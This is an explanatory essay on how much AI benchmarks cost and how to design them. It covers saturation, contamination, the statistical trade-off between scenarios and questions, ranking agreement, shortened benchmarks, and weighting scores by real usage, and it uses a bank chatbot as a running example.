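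Agents, which work in many steps and use software tools, can cost far more per item. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI models up to $300 per problem to settle 68 open problems in mathematics. One model could therefore cost up to $20,400 and all five up to $102,000, more than the estimate for all of HELM. The dataset was comparatively cheap to build. Bloom selected the problems from a list of 652, and nobody had to write the answers because the program Lean checks whether a proof is valid.

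Human grading can cost more than running the model. First Proof (2026) tested five AI systems on ten new mathematics research problems in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven and cost $36 to run on all ten, while a more elaborate system built on the same model solved nine and cost $1,888. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days to grade the solutions. Assuming eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours on at most 50 solutions, or at least 9.6 hours each. At $100 an hour, the grading would cost $48,000.

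Evaluators often repeat a test because a model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the hardest part of FrontierMath. The model solved six of 48 problems each time, but not the same six, for a total of eight across both runs. Repetition reduces this kind of uncertainty, but it multiplies the running cost without adding new questions.

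### How long a dataset lasts

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath's hardest part, Tier 4, reached that point in 14 months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, typically spending a few weeks of research on each. The best score was about 5% in July 2025. henry reports that by September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and GPT-6 Astra 97.6%.

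The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. The June 2026 update corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. Even if all 19 had been impossible to get right as written, a model could still have scored 62% on the old version, so these changes explain little of the rise from 5%. The new version has 41 private problems, and a score of 97.6% means 40 were solved, so a better model could solve only one more.

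A benchmark costs more per month of use if it is useful only briefly. If each of the 50 Tier 4 problems took two full weeks of work at $100 an hour, the set would cost $400,000, or about $29,000 a month over its 14 months of use. Epoch had once written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. If the test had remained useful for just ten years, the same work would have cost about $3,300 a month.

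Contamination can make a dataset useless sooner. MMLU was especially vulnerable because students had collected its questions from free sources online, which saved the cost of writing them. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 of its questions and found 13.8% of them online with the correct answer. When they had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions so that each referred to its subject indirectly, the average accuracy of six models fell by 7 points.

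This second result is weaker than it looks because indirect wording may make a question harder, and 100 questions are too few to measure small changes for any one model. When GPT-4o merely paraphrased the questions, its own accuracy rose by nearly 9 points, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell by nearly 14. Familiar wording may explain some of that difference, but GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in answering questions it had worded itself.

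Keeping questions secret slows contamination, but people still have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, and Epoch withheld the other 20. First Proof instead uses new problems for each batch and publishes the old ones with their solutions. Outsiders can then check everything, but the organizers have to find ten more problems and gather the graders again.

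Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, now lists HLE and GPQA Diamond as "legacy" evaluations. Customer questions at a bank may become easy for models just as quickly. A company that wants to rank the leading models has to buy a new test when the old one becomes too easy. But the bank needs to know whether its chatbot is good enough, and a test that every candidate passes can still show that if its content is right.

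### Why designers build small sets

Adding a use costs much more than adding a question. To test Spanish as well as English, the bank must find Spanish-speaking writers and checkers, adapt its rubrics and audit the result, and it can reuse little apart from the software. It must therefore pay most of *A* in the formula again for each new use. Designers with a fixed budget therefore tend to cover few scenarios, and they favour those, such as exams and software repairs, where experts are easier to find and answers easier to check than for an angry letter to a bank.

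The cost of expert-written questions also keeps test sets small. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its main index, and six of them have fewer than 150 items. One science test has only 40 problems, which each model attempts five times.

The best argument for spending the money on checking concerns errors that more questions can't remove. Suppose a model would answer 90% of customers' questions correctly. On 400 well-checked questions sampled from the same range, its score would have a standard error of

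$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{400}} = 0.015$$

or 1.5 points. On 10,000 unchecked questions the standard error would be only 0.3 points or so. But if 6.49% of those had wrong reference answers, as in MMLU, and the model got no credit for them, its expected score would be 0.9 × 0.9351, or 84.2%. The larger test would be very precise and nearly six points too low. A million questions of the same quality would give the same wrong answer.

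The larger set might be better for choosing between two models. If the second model's true accuracy is 87%, errors spread evenly over the unchecked questions would lower both scores but shrink the gap only from 3 points to 2.8. That gap would be clear with 10,000 questions but could easily be chance with 400, where the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points if the results were independent. Errors in HLE also hardly affected the order of models. Correcting them raised the scores of the seven models that Zhai and colleagues compare by between 7.8 and 11.5 points, and the only change in ranking was that two models no longer tied.

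But errors are not always spread evenly, as the virology questions show. The bank would have to check at least a sample of its 10,000 questions to know whether it could ignore the mistakes. It would also need accurate answers if it wanted to set a minimum standard instead of picking the better model.

Checking matters most when models rarely fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four close variants, and only about 20% are public. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and the variants in a group. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts partly because a failure would be surprising, so these figures do not show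 how often the models fail in ordinary use. But with single-try failure rates of 2% to 4%, an answer key with MMLU's error rate would have produced more false failures than real ones.

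## Dividing a budget between more questions and more uses

The standard error of 1.5 points for 400 well-checked questions depended on the assumption that the questions came from the whole range of things customers ask. If the bank writes all 400 about lost cards, the same formula gives only the uncertainty in the model's score on lost cards. To estimate how well the model handles customers' questions in general, the bank also has to account for how much the score might have differed if it had picked another use.

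### Two sources of error

Suppose customers use the chatbot in hundreds of ways. The bank draws *K* of these scenarios at random and writes *n* questions for each. The model's score on question *i* in scenario *k* is

$$s_{ki} = \mu + u_k + e_{ki}$$

Here *μ* is the model's average accuracy over all the uses, which is what the bank wants to know. The term *u<sub>k</sub>* is the amount by which accuracy in scenario *k* differs from that average, and *e<sub>ki</sub>* is whatever remains, such as the luck of getting an easy question. Call the variance of the first term *B*, for "between scenarios", and the variance of the second *W*, for "within scenarios". The test score is *μ* plus an average of *K* values of *u* and an average of *Kn* values of *e*. The variance of an average of independent values is their variance divided by their number, so the standard error of the score is

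$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{B}{K} + \frac{W}{Kn}}$$

Every extra question shrinks the second term, but only extra scenarios shrink the first.

Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly on average, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points between uses. Then *B* is 0.15², or 0.0225. Answers are either right or wrong, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which leaves 0.1375 for *W*. A spread of 15 points is not extreme, given that one model in HELM averaged 66.7% on the RAFT tasks but scored 40.8% on one of them.

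If the bank writes 1,000 questions about a single use, the standard error is 15 points. With 50 questions for each of 20 uses, it is 3.6 points, and with 10 questions for each of 100 uses, it is 1.9. All three designs have 1,000 questions, so the ordinary formula, which ignores how questions are grouped by use, would give about 1.3 points for each. The 1,000 questions about one use estimate the overall average about as precisely as seven questions, each about a different use.

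Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured a smaller version of this effect inside existing benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error of a real model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects Miller's correction to the two-level model above. They agree under matching assumptions, but the two-level model's single value for *B* is only an approximation when some groups of questions are much more repetitive than others.

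No correction can help a benchmark with one scenario, because its data contain no information about *B*. With a single group, Miller's formula gives an error of almost exactly zero, since the deviations from the average sum to zero. The bank would have to get *B* from another source, such as a pilot test on a few different uses.

Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, found that HELM had plenty of questions but too few scenarios. They repeatedly drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16 core scenarios, allowing repeats, and checked how much the results for 37 models changed. The ranking, the scores and the winner all depended heavily on which scenarios they drew, and they compare drawing conclusions from 16 datasets to doing psychology with 16 people. The questions mattered far less, and using only a tenth of them left the ranking nearly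 the same. They therefore advise against saving money by dropping whole datasets, as the short version of BIG-bench does.

Their method treats HELM's scenarios as a random sample from many equally good ones, but Liang and colleagues chose the scenarios to cover different tasks, so the method probably makes the choice look somewhat more arbitrary than it was.

### How many questions to write for each use

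If scenarios cost nothing to add, the bank should write one question for each of 1,000 uses. In practice each new use needs its own experts, instructions and audit. Let *F* be the cost of setting up a scenario and *c* the cost of each usable question. With a total budget of *C*, the bank can afford *K* = *C*/(*F* + *cn*) scenarios. Putting this into the formula for the variance gives

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{C}\left(B + \frac{W}{n}\right)(F + cn) = \frac{1}{C}\left(BF + Wc + Bcn + \frac{WF}{n}\right)$$

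Only the last two terms depend on *n*. One grows as the bank adds questions to each scenario and the other shrinks. Their sum is smallest where the derivative, *Bc* − *WF*/*n*², is zero, which happens at

$$n^* = \sqrt{\frac{F}{c}\cdot\frac{W}{B}}$$

The best number of questions per scenario doesn't depend on the budget, so a bank with more money should buy more scenarios of the same size. If a scenario costs $5,000 to set up and a question costs $50, the best number is √(100 × 6.11), or about 25. The table shows what the bank could buy for about $50,000.

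| Scenarios | Questions in each | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 6.9 points |
| 8 | 25 | 200 | 5.9 points |
| 9 | 11 | 99 | 6.2 points |

The 200 questions in the third row give a far better estimate than the 900 in the first. The last three rows are fairly close, so the bank does not need to find the exact optimum. Halving the error from 5.9 points to 3.0 would still require 32 scenarios and $200,000.

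The best number of questions per use also changes little with the assumptions. At the higher prices in the earlier example, $10,000 for the fixed costs and $200 for each usable question, it is about 17. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that on MMLU, differences between questions within a subject contribute 72.2% of the variance of the estimated score, and differences between subjects contribute 7.7%. With that ratio and the original prices, the bank should write about 31 questions per use. But MMLU's subjects are all multiple-choice exams, and they probably resemble each other more than reporting a stolen card resembles comparing mortgages. The bank's *B* is therefore probably larger, which would lower the best number.

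Medical researchers face the same choice when they randomize whole clinics in a trial and must decide how many patients to recruit in each. *Optimal allocation of subjects in a cluster randomized trial* (2018) cites work on the problem going back to 1997 and extends it to clinics with different costs. It makes sense to recruit more people where recruiting is cheaper. For the bank, that means writing more questions about overdraft fees, which any former call-centre worker can check, than about inheritance disputes, which need a lawyer.

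The bank faces similar choices when it runs the test, because it can spend a fixed number of model calls on new questions, different wordings of the instructions, or repeats of the same question. Repeats have limited value. In an example of Miller's where questions are spread evenly from impossible to certain, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The division of calls can still make a noticeable difference. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, with a budget of 1,100 answers each. Its method of dividing the calls between new tasks and repeats made the confidence intervals a median of 30.6% narrower than random sampling did.

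### When the uses are not a random sample

Everything so far assumes that the bank draws its scenarios at random from real use, with common uses more likely to come up than rare ones. Test makers rarely do this. HELM's tasks came from the tracks of a research conference, and designers with little money tend to choose uses for which they can find experts.

A biased choice adds an error that neither more questions nor more scenarios can remove. If the uses that are easy to test differ from all uses by an average of *b*, the expected squared error becomes

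$$b^2 + \frac{B}{K} + \frac{W}{Kn}$$

Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on the uses that are easy to test and 80% of the time overall. If the bank tested 100 of the easy uses with 10 questions each, it would calculate a standard error of under 2 points, but its estimate of overall accuracy would be about 10 points too high. To detect this error, the bank would need a record of what customers ask that is independent of the test.

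The formula can also overstate the error. If the chatbot has only 20 uses and the bank tests all of them, the choice of scenarios adds no random error and the first term disappears. With 50 questions for each use, the error falls from 3.6 points to 1.2. Testing every use could be realistic for a tool that only sorts messages into departments, but not for a chatbot that lets customers type anything.

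Rare cases that the bank adds on purpose, such as a customer whom a fraudster is coaching, need a separate score. If they make up one conversation in 5,000, counting them at full weight in the average would distort the estimate.

### Comparing two models

The bank began by choosing between two models, and for that it doesn't need to know either model's accuracy. If both models answer the same questions, a hard set lowers both scores and much of the bad luck cancels out. In the formula, *B* becomes the variance of the gap between the models from one use to another:

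$$B_{\text{gap}} = B_1 + B_2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(u_1, u_2)$$

Suppose both models vary between uses by 15 points, as before, but mostly do badly on the same uses, with a correlation of 0.9. Then *B*<sub>gap</sub> is 0.0045, a fifth of the value for one model. If their scores on individual questions within a use have a correlation of 0.5, the within-scenario variance stays at 0.1375. With 20 uses and 50 questions for each, the standard error of the gap is 1.9 points. If the bank had tested the two models on separately drawn uses and questions, the standard error would be 5.0 points, and a lead of 5 points that would be convincing on shared questions could easily be chance.

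This also changes the best design. At $5,000 per scenario and $50 per question, a bank that only wants to compare these two models should write about 55 questions for each use instead of 25. It needs fewer uses because the gap between the models varies less from use to use than their scores do. If one model led by the same amount in every use, a single use would be enough to find the better one.

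Even so, small tests can detect only large gaps. Miller calculates that a benchmark needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, assuming, among other things, that a model's answers don't vary randomly. With more realistic variation, a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points. Sampling ten answers to each question reduces this to 7.5 points. These calculations apply only to the kind of question in the benchmark. In the bank's example, a thousand questions about lost cards would show which model handles lost cards better, but the gap in other uses typically differs from the average gap by almost 7 points.

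When another language model grades the answers, its biases add error. A grader that is biased towards one model's style will favour that model on every question, so adding questions doesn't remove the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) analysed 350,000 marks that nine graders gave to a range of systems, and measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, two graders with 30 questions reached a reliability of 0.75, which took one grader 77 questions. One grader would not have reached 0.80 with any number of questions.

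The problem nearly disappeared when Anand asked graders which of two answers was better instead of asking for a mark. One grader was then enough, at least for the 11 systems in the experiment. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so evaluators have to run each comparison in both orders.

### Benchmarks as ranking devices

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks, arguing that they rank models well even when their scores are poor predictions. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should restrict access to test data, because anyone who keeps adjusting a model to do well on a test will end up with an inflated score. Researchers instead put the tests on the internet and reused them for years.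 In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt asks why this worked.

His main evidence comes from image recognition. More than 15,000 papers used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied collection. Researchers also built ImageNot, a noisy collection of web images made to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

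Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, carried out the best-known test of this idea. They made a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 pictures by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took images from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. Every model did worse on the new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. The top model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third. AlexNet, the model that had started the boom in neural networks in 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th place. A straight line described the relationship well:

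$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because the new pictures were a little harder, and they could almost recover the old scores by keeping only the easiest candidates. The drop was too large to be chance, because with 10,000 pictures the margin of error was about one point. If years of tuning to the old test had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had gone through the most tuning. The slope of 1.11 means that they lost slightly less. So a small, unintended difference in how people selected the pictures moved the scores by about as much as five years of progress. A bank that repeats its own test with new writers could see a similar shift without any change in the model.

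### Whether language model rankings agree

The ImageNet models had all learned the same task from the same training pictures, whereas language models learn from different and often secret collections of text. Hardt compares ranking language models to grading an exam for which a weaker student may have crammed harder.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) measured how much rankings disagree and how much of the disagreement comes from the models' preparation for the tests. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared each pair of rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better roughly 24% of the time. Benchmarks on the same subject agreed only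 slightly more, with a tau of 0.55 for the two mathematics tests.

They then gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. The average rose to 0.76, or disagreement on about 12% of pairs of models, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar effect for the two mathematics tests with a method that needs no training data.

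This is somewhat reassuring for a company that plans to train a model further on its own data, since the best candidate on one task is then likely to be good on others. A company that uses a model as sold should expect agreement closer to the first figure. Agreement may be even lower when the models are close in ability. The models in the study had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and almost any benchmark can separate the largest from the smallest. Kearns likewise found that the main factor behind a large set of benchmark scores seemed to be little more than model size. The bank is choosing between two good models, and Epoch AI found that two such models with nearly equal benchmark scores differed clearly in real work.

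Combining benchmarks into one ranking can also make the order of two models depend on which other models are ranked. HELM ranks models by how often each one beats the others, averaged over scenarios. Perlitz and colleagues found that the top two, from OpenAI and Cohere, swapped places depending on whether a smaller Cohere model was included. A weaker model helps one rival's average more than the other's if it loses to the first in every scenario but to the second in only some. A bank choosing between two models can avoid this by comparing them directly.

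The number of questions is also a poor guide to how well a benchmark ranks models. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order of small models would predict the order of larger ones trained on the same data. Across benchmarks, the share of correct predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratio of the spread of scores between models to the random movement in a model's score near the end of training. Neither the spread nor the random movement was much use alone. Some subsets with less than half of a benchmark's questions gave better predictions than the full benchmark.

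### Shortened benchmarks

If some questions add little, evaluators can save money by leaving them out. Perlitz and colleagues designed a version of HELM that first tests a model on a small sample of questions and tests it further only if it ranks high enough for its exact place to matter. This cut computation by a factor of up to 200, with little change in the rankings.

More elaborate methods use item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the ability of the person or model and on two properties of the question. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give the standard version as

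$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \delta)}}$$

where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the question's difficulty and *α* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for a question with a discrimination of 1 and 88% for a question with a discrimination of 2.

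The information that a question gives about a model's ability is *α*²*p*(1 − *p*), where *α* is the question's discrimination and *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. For a given *α*, this is greatest when *p* is 50%, and about a thirteenth as much when *p* is 98%. A good short test therefore contains questions that discriminate well and are neither too easy nor too hard for the model being tested.

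To shorten a benchmark, researchers first collect many models' answers to every question and estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. A new model then answers only a few questions. Researchers use those answers to estimate its ability, calculate its chance of answering each remaining question correctly, and average the results to predict its full score. tinyBenchmarks and metabench choose a fixed set of questions in advance. Fluid Benchmarking chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers, as some computerized exams do.

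Krumdick and colleagues extended this across subjects by estimating several abilities for each model instead of one. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. For a model new to the system, 16 well-chosen questions were enough to predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of under 7 points. With 128 questions, the error was still above 5 points. For a fixed number of questions, predictions generally improved when the questions came from more tasks, much as in the bank's calculation. Choosing questions with less to read and write where possible reduced the total text a model had to process by 85%, because the longest tasks required up to 60 times as much text per question as the shortest.

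An average error of almost 7 points is too large to separate the bank's two candidates, which were 3 points apart. The result also depends on earlier models. The new model had not attempted any of the 112 tasks, but the researchers knew how hard the questions were because 55 earlier models had answered all of them. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of the problem, which requires a model's answers to other tasks and other models' answers to the untried task to predict the model's score on it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which fills in missing scores across 133 benchmarks, treats scarce results and a lack of similar benchmarks as possible sources of error. A new set of questions about a bank's own terms would have both problems.

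These methods therefore reduce the cost of running a test but do not extend it to new uses. The saving is substantial for agents that may cost $300 per problem. But a bank with 200 short questions might pay only a few dollars for a full run, compared with $50,000 for writing the questions. To test how the model handles disputes over foreign card payments, the bank would still have to pay the $5,000 to set up the scenario and have someone write the 25 questions.

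## Checking a test's content against what people use models for

Even when a test is too small to include questions for every use, evaluators can find out which uses it leaves out and how common they are. They list the uses, estimate each one's share of all use, match the test's questions to the list, recalculate the score with those shares as weights, and work out how far the untested uses could change the result.

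### Listing the uses

A test can look complete if the list of uses it is checked against is coarse enough. OpenAI's public statistics on ChatGPT group messages into seven topics, such as writing and technical help, so a test with one question per topic would cover all of them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) uses a finer list for work, with 165 activities such as preparing instructional materials and analysing business data. If each question represented one activity, the same seven questions would cover at most seven of the 165.

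Neither list is detailed enough for a bank, since a question about an overdraft fee would probably fall into the same category as one about a football result. The bank would do better to sort a few thousand of its own letters and phone calls. Published statistics are more useful to people who test general-purpose assistants, though HELM's makers did not have them in 2022.

### Estimating their shares

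More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) reviews the statistics that OpenAI released in October 2026. The statistics are based on a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts. A language model gives each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI then groups into seven topics.

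| Type of request | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness) | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing, editing and translation | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help (programming, mathematics, data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |

Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Data* that requests for information made up about another fifth of messages, roughly the same share as writing. The remaining sixth or so was small talk, role-play, personal reflection and messages that fit no other topic. Over the same period, work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. An evaluator who still used the July 2024 shares would weight technical help at almost three times its current share.

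The 4.6% for technical help may be too low, however, because OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that its figures probably understate business and technical use. They exclude business accounts, people who have deleted their accounts or kept their data out of training, and all use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Some of the fall in technical help may therefore come from programmers moving to Codex.

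In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) classifies what its model Claude produces. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth, even excluding Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

These percentages are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic counts conversations and OpenAI counts messages. In Claude's chat products, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Suppose nine people each ask one factual question and a tenth person writes a blog post in 13 messages. Writing then makes up 10% of the conversations but 59% of the messages (13 of 22). An evaluator has to decide which share is the better weight, and neither measures how many people had a given need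 or how much it mattered to them.

Shares also vary with time and place. Anthropic found that personal use of Claude's chat products rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Anthropic (2026) based the March edition on a sample from 5 to 12 February, which missed this peak. In the second quarter of 2026, images and other media accounted for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia.

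Much of the use is also spread over tasks that are each rare. The Decoder (2026) reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude's website in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Even a thorough test of those ten tasks would have left out the other 81%.

Some errors come from the counting itself. OpenAI explains in the notes to an earlier release that it adds random noise to the figures to protect privacy, and that figures based on few messages are less precise. The language model that labels the messages can also make mistakes, and it has to choose one label even when a user asks for both a translation and legal advice in the same message.

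A usage count includes only what people already do with a product. Media requests rose after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and people probably avoid tasks they have seen models do badly. If a bank's current chatbot can't handle disputed payments, its logs may contain few requests about them because customers have learned to phone instead.

Outside researchers have trouble checking these statistics. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most of the data and that their published analyses often address the companies' own questions. Public collections of conversations exist, but they contain more casual use. In a pilot, three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude, but Anthropic ran the data collection.

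### Matching items to uses

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it contains, so someone has to look at the items to find out which uses it covers. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) points out that a poetry benchmark may contain no requests for haiku, and that a BIG-bench task called "Hindu Knowledge" has questions about the hierarchy of deities but none about the origins of sacred texts.

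A benchmark's documentation often doesn't help much. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned contested ideas, such as harmlessness, which leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Developers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to in 53.4% of cases, and compared its results with a more realistic setting in 31.2%.

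Fewer than 10% of the papers reviewed used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a question in plain English into a working database query. Another 28.5% used only artificial tasks, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. These percentages are somewhat rough because they depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

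The way benchmarks choose items also makes it hard to connect scores with use. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their items at random, and 7.0% chose all of them that way. 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available, and a further 27.0% did so in part. Even a random sample represents only the collection it was drawn from, so randomly chosen exam questions may not reflect what people use models for.

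The categories also don't match, because usage studies sort messages by what the user wants, while researchers often name benchmarks after abilities. In Bean and colleagues' review, 18.5% of the benchmarks were about reasoning, which isn't one of OpenAI's topics, so someone has to decide whether success at logic puzzles is evidence that a model gives good practical advice. Some uses may have almost no matching benchmarks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues list an excessive focus on text and on one-time tests among the common problems, although people now use models for images and in long conversations.

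BenchBrowser makes the search easier. A user types in a purpose, such as "organic chemistry", and in about five seconds gets the most relevant items from a database of about 70,000, drawn from more than 20 suites. Since people describe purposes in words that seldom appear in test questions, a language model first writes three sample questions for the purpose, in different formats. The software turns these into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and finds the items whose numbers are closest. A language model then removes the items that are clearly off topic.

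Diddee and colleagues checked what share of the top 20 results were at least partly relevant, mostly using a language model as the judge. The share was 89% for broad subjects such as law, 84% for skills such as creative writing, and 56% for concrete applications such as tips for winter gardening. The tool therefore works least well on the kind of request that a bank would type in. This may be partly because the benchmarks contain few items of that kind, but a poor result can't show whether the items are missing or the search failed to find them.

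The tool can still reveal large gaps. When Diddee and colleagues changed "programming in Python" to "programming in Go", the number of available items fell sharply. A company that writes software in Go would learn that a high "programming" score is mostly evidence of how well a model programs in Python.

### Reweighting the scores

Once each item belongs to a use, the evaluator can replace the suite's weights with the shares of real use:

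$$S_{\text{use}} = \sum_{k} w_k S_k$$

*S<sub>k</sub>* is the model's score on use *k*, and *w<sub>k</sub>* is that use's share, where the shares add up to 1. Suppose a suite has 1,000 items, 60% about coding, 30% about facts and 10% about writing, but the people who will use the model mostly want help with writing.

| Use | Model A | Model B | Share of suite | Share of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
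| Coding | 90 | 70 | 60% | 10% |
| Facts | 70 | 75 | 30% | 40% |
| Writing | 60 | 80 | 10% | 50% |
| **Average with suite weights** | **81** | **72.5** | | |
| **Average with usage weights** | **67** | **77** | | |

Model A leads by 8.5 points on the suite's own average, but model B leads by 10 points when the weights match actual use. Both averages come from the same answers, so anyone who has the scores for each use can reweight them without running the models again.

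The new average is less precise because the 100 writing items now determine half of it. If each item is scored as right or wrong, the standard error of model A's score rises from 1.2 points to 2.7. This doesn't include how much its accuracy would vary with other kinds of writing. An evaluator who knows the shares in advance can avoid most of this loss of precision by including more items for the common uses.

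Reweighting also assumes that the items for each use resemble what people do. If all 100 writing items ask for summaries of news articles and most users write emails, the calculation gives half the weight to a score that provides little evidence of how well models write emails. The choice of items can also change how models rank. Diddee and colleagues found that the best models on BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could drop almost to last place when items on the same subject asked them to complete a passage.

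### Bounding what is missing

No set of weights can produce a score for a use that has no items. Suppose coding, facts and writing make up only 70% of what people do with the models, and the suite has nothing on the other 30%. The simplest way to deal with this is to calculate the total twice, once with a score of 0 on the missing part and once with 100. If *m* is the missing share, the true score lies between

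$$(1-m)\,S_{\text{use}} \quad\text{and}\quad (1-m)\,S_{\text{use}} + 100m$$

This gives a range of 46.9 to 76.9 for model A and 53.9 to 83.9 for model B. The ranges overlap, so the test can't establish which model is better overall. Adding items on coding, facts and writing would not narrow either range, because the 30-point width comes entirely from the missing uses.

The ranges are wide because they allow for extreme cases, such as one model answering everything correctly where the other always fails. It may be more useful to calculate how large a lead model A would need on the missing 30% to change the order. Model B's 10-point lead on the tested 70% contributes 0.7 × 10, or 7 points, to the total, so model A would have to beat it by at least 23.3 points on the missing 30% (7 ÷ 0.3) to catch up. Model A's biggest lead on any tested use was 20 points, on coding. It might catch up if the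 missing uses are mostly data analysis, which resembles coding, but probably not if they are mostly personal advice.

The same arithmetic shows how much of real use a test must cover to guarantee that model B is ahead overall. If B leads by 10 points on the tested uses, the untested share must be below 9.1% (10 ÷ 110). Few test suites for general-purpose assistants could meet that standard, because so much of what people ask these assistants to do consists of individually rare tasks, but a suite for a bank chatbot that answers questions about six products might.

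### Turning practitioners' use cases into scenarios

To narrow the range, the bank has to write items for the missing uses, but a label such as "call-centre support" is too vague to write items from. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) propose a way to turn such labels into something testable, which they tried with experts from the US financial industry.

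Each expert fills in a worksheet covering the use case, the sector, the people who use the system or feel its effects indirectly, the intended outcomes, the expected good and bad impacts, and the measures of success. Their use cases included gathering evidence of financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, drafting credit memos and supporting staff in an internal call centre.

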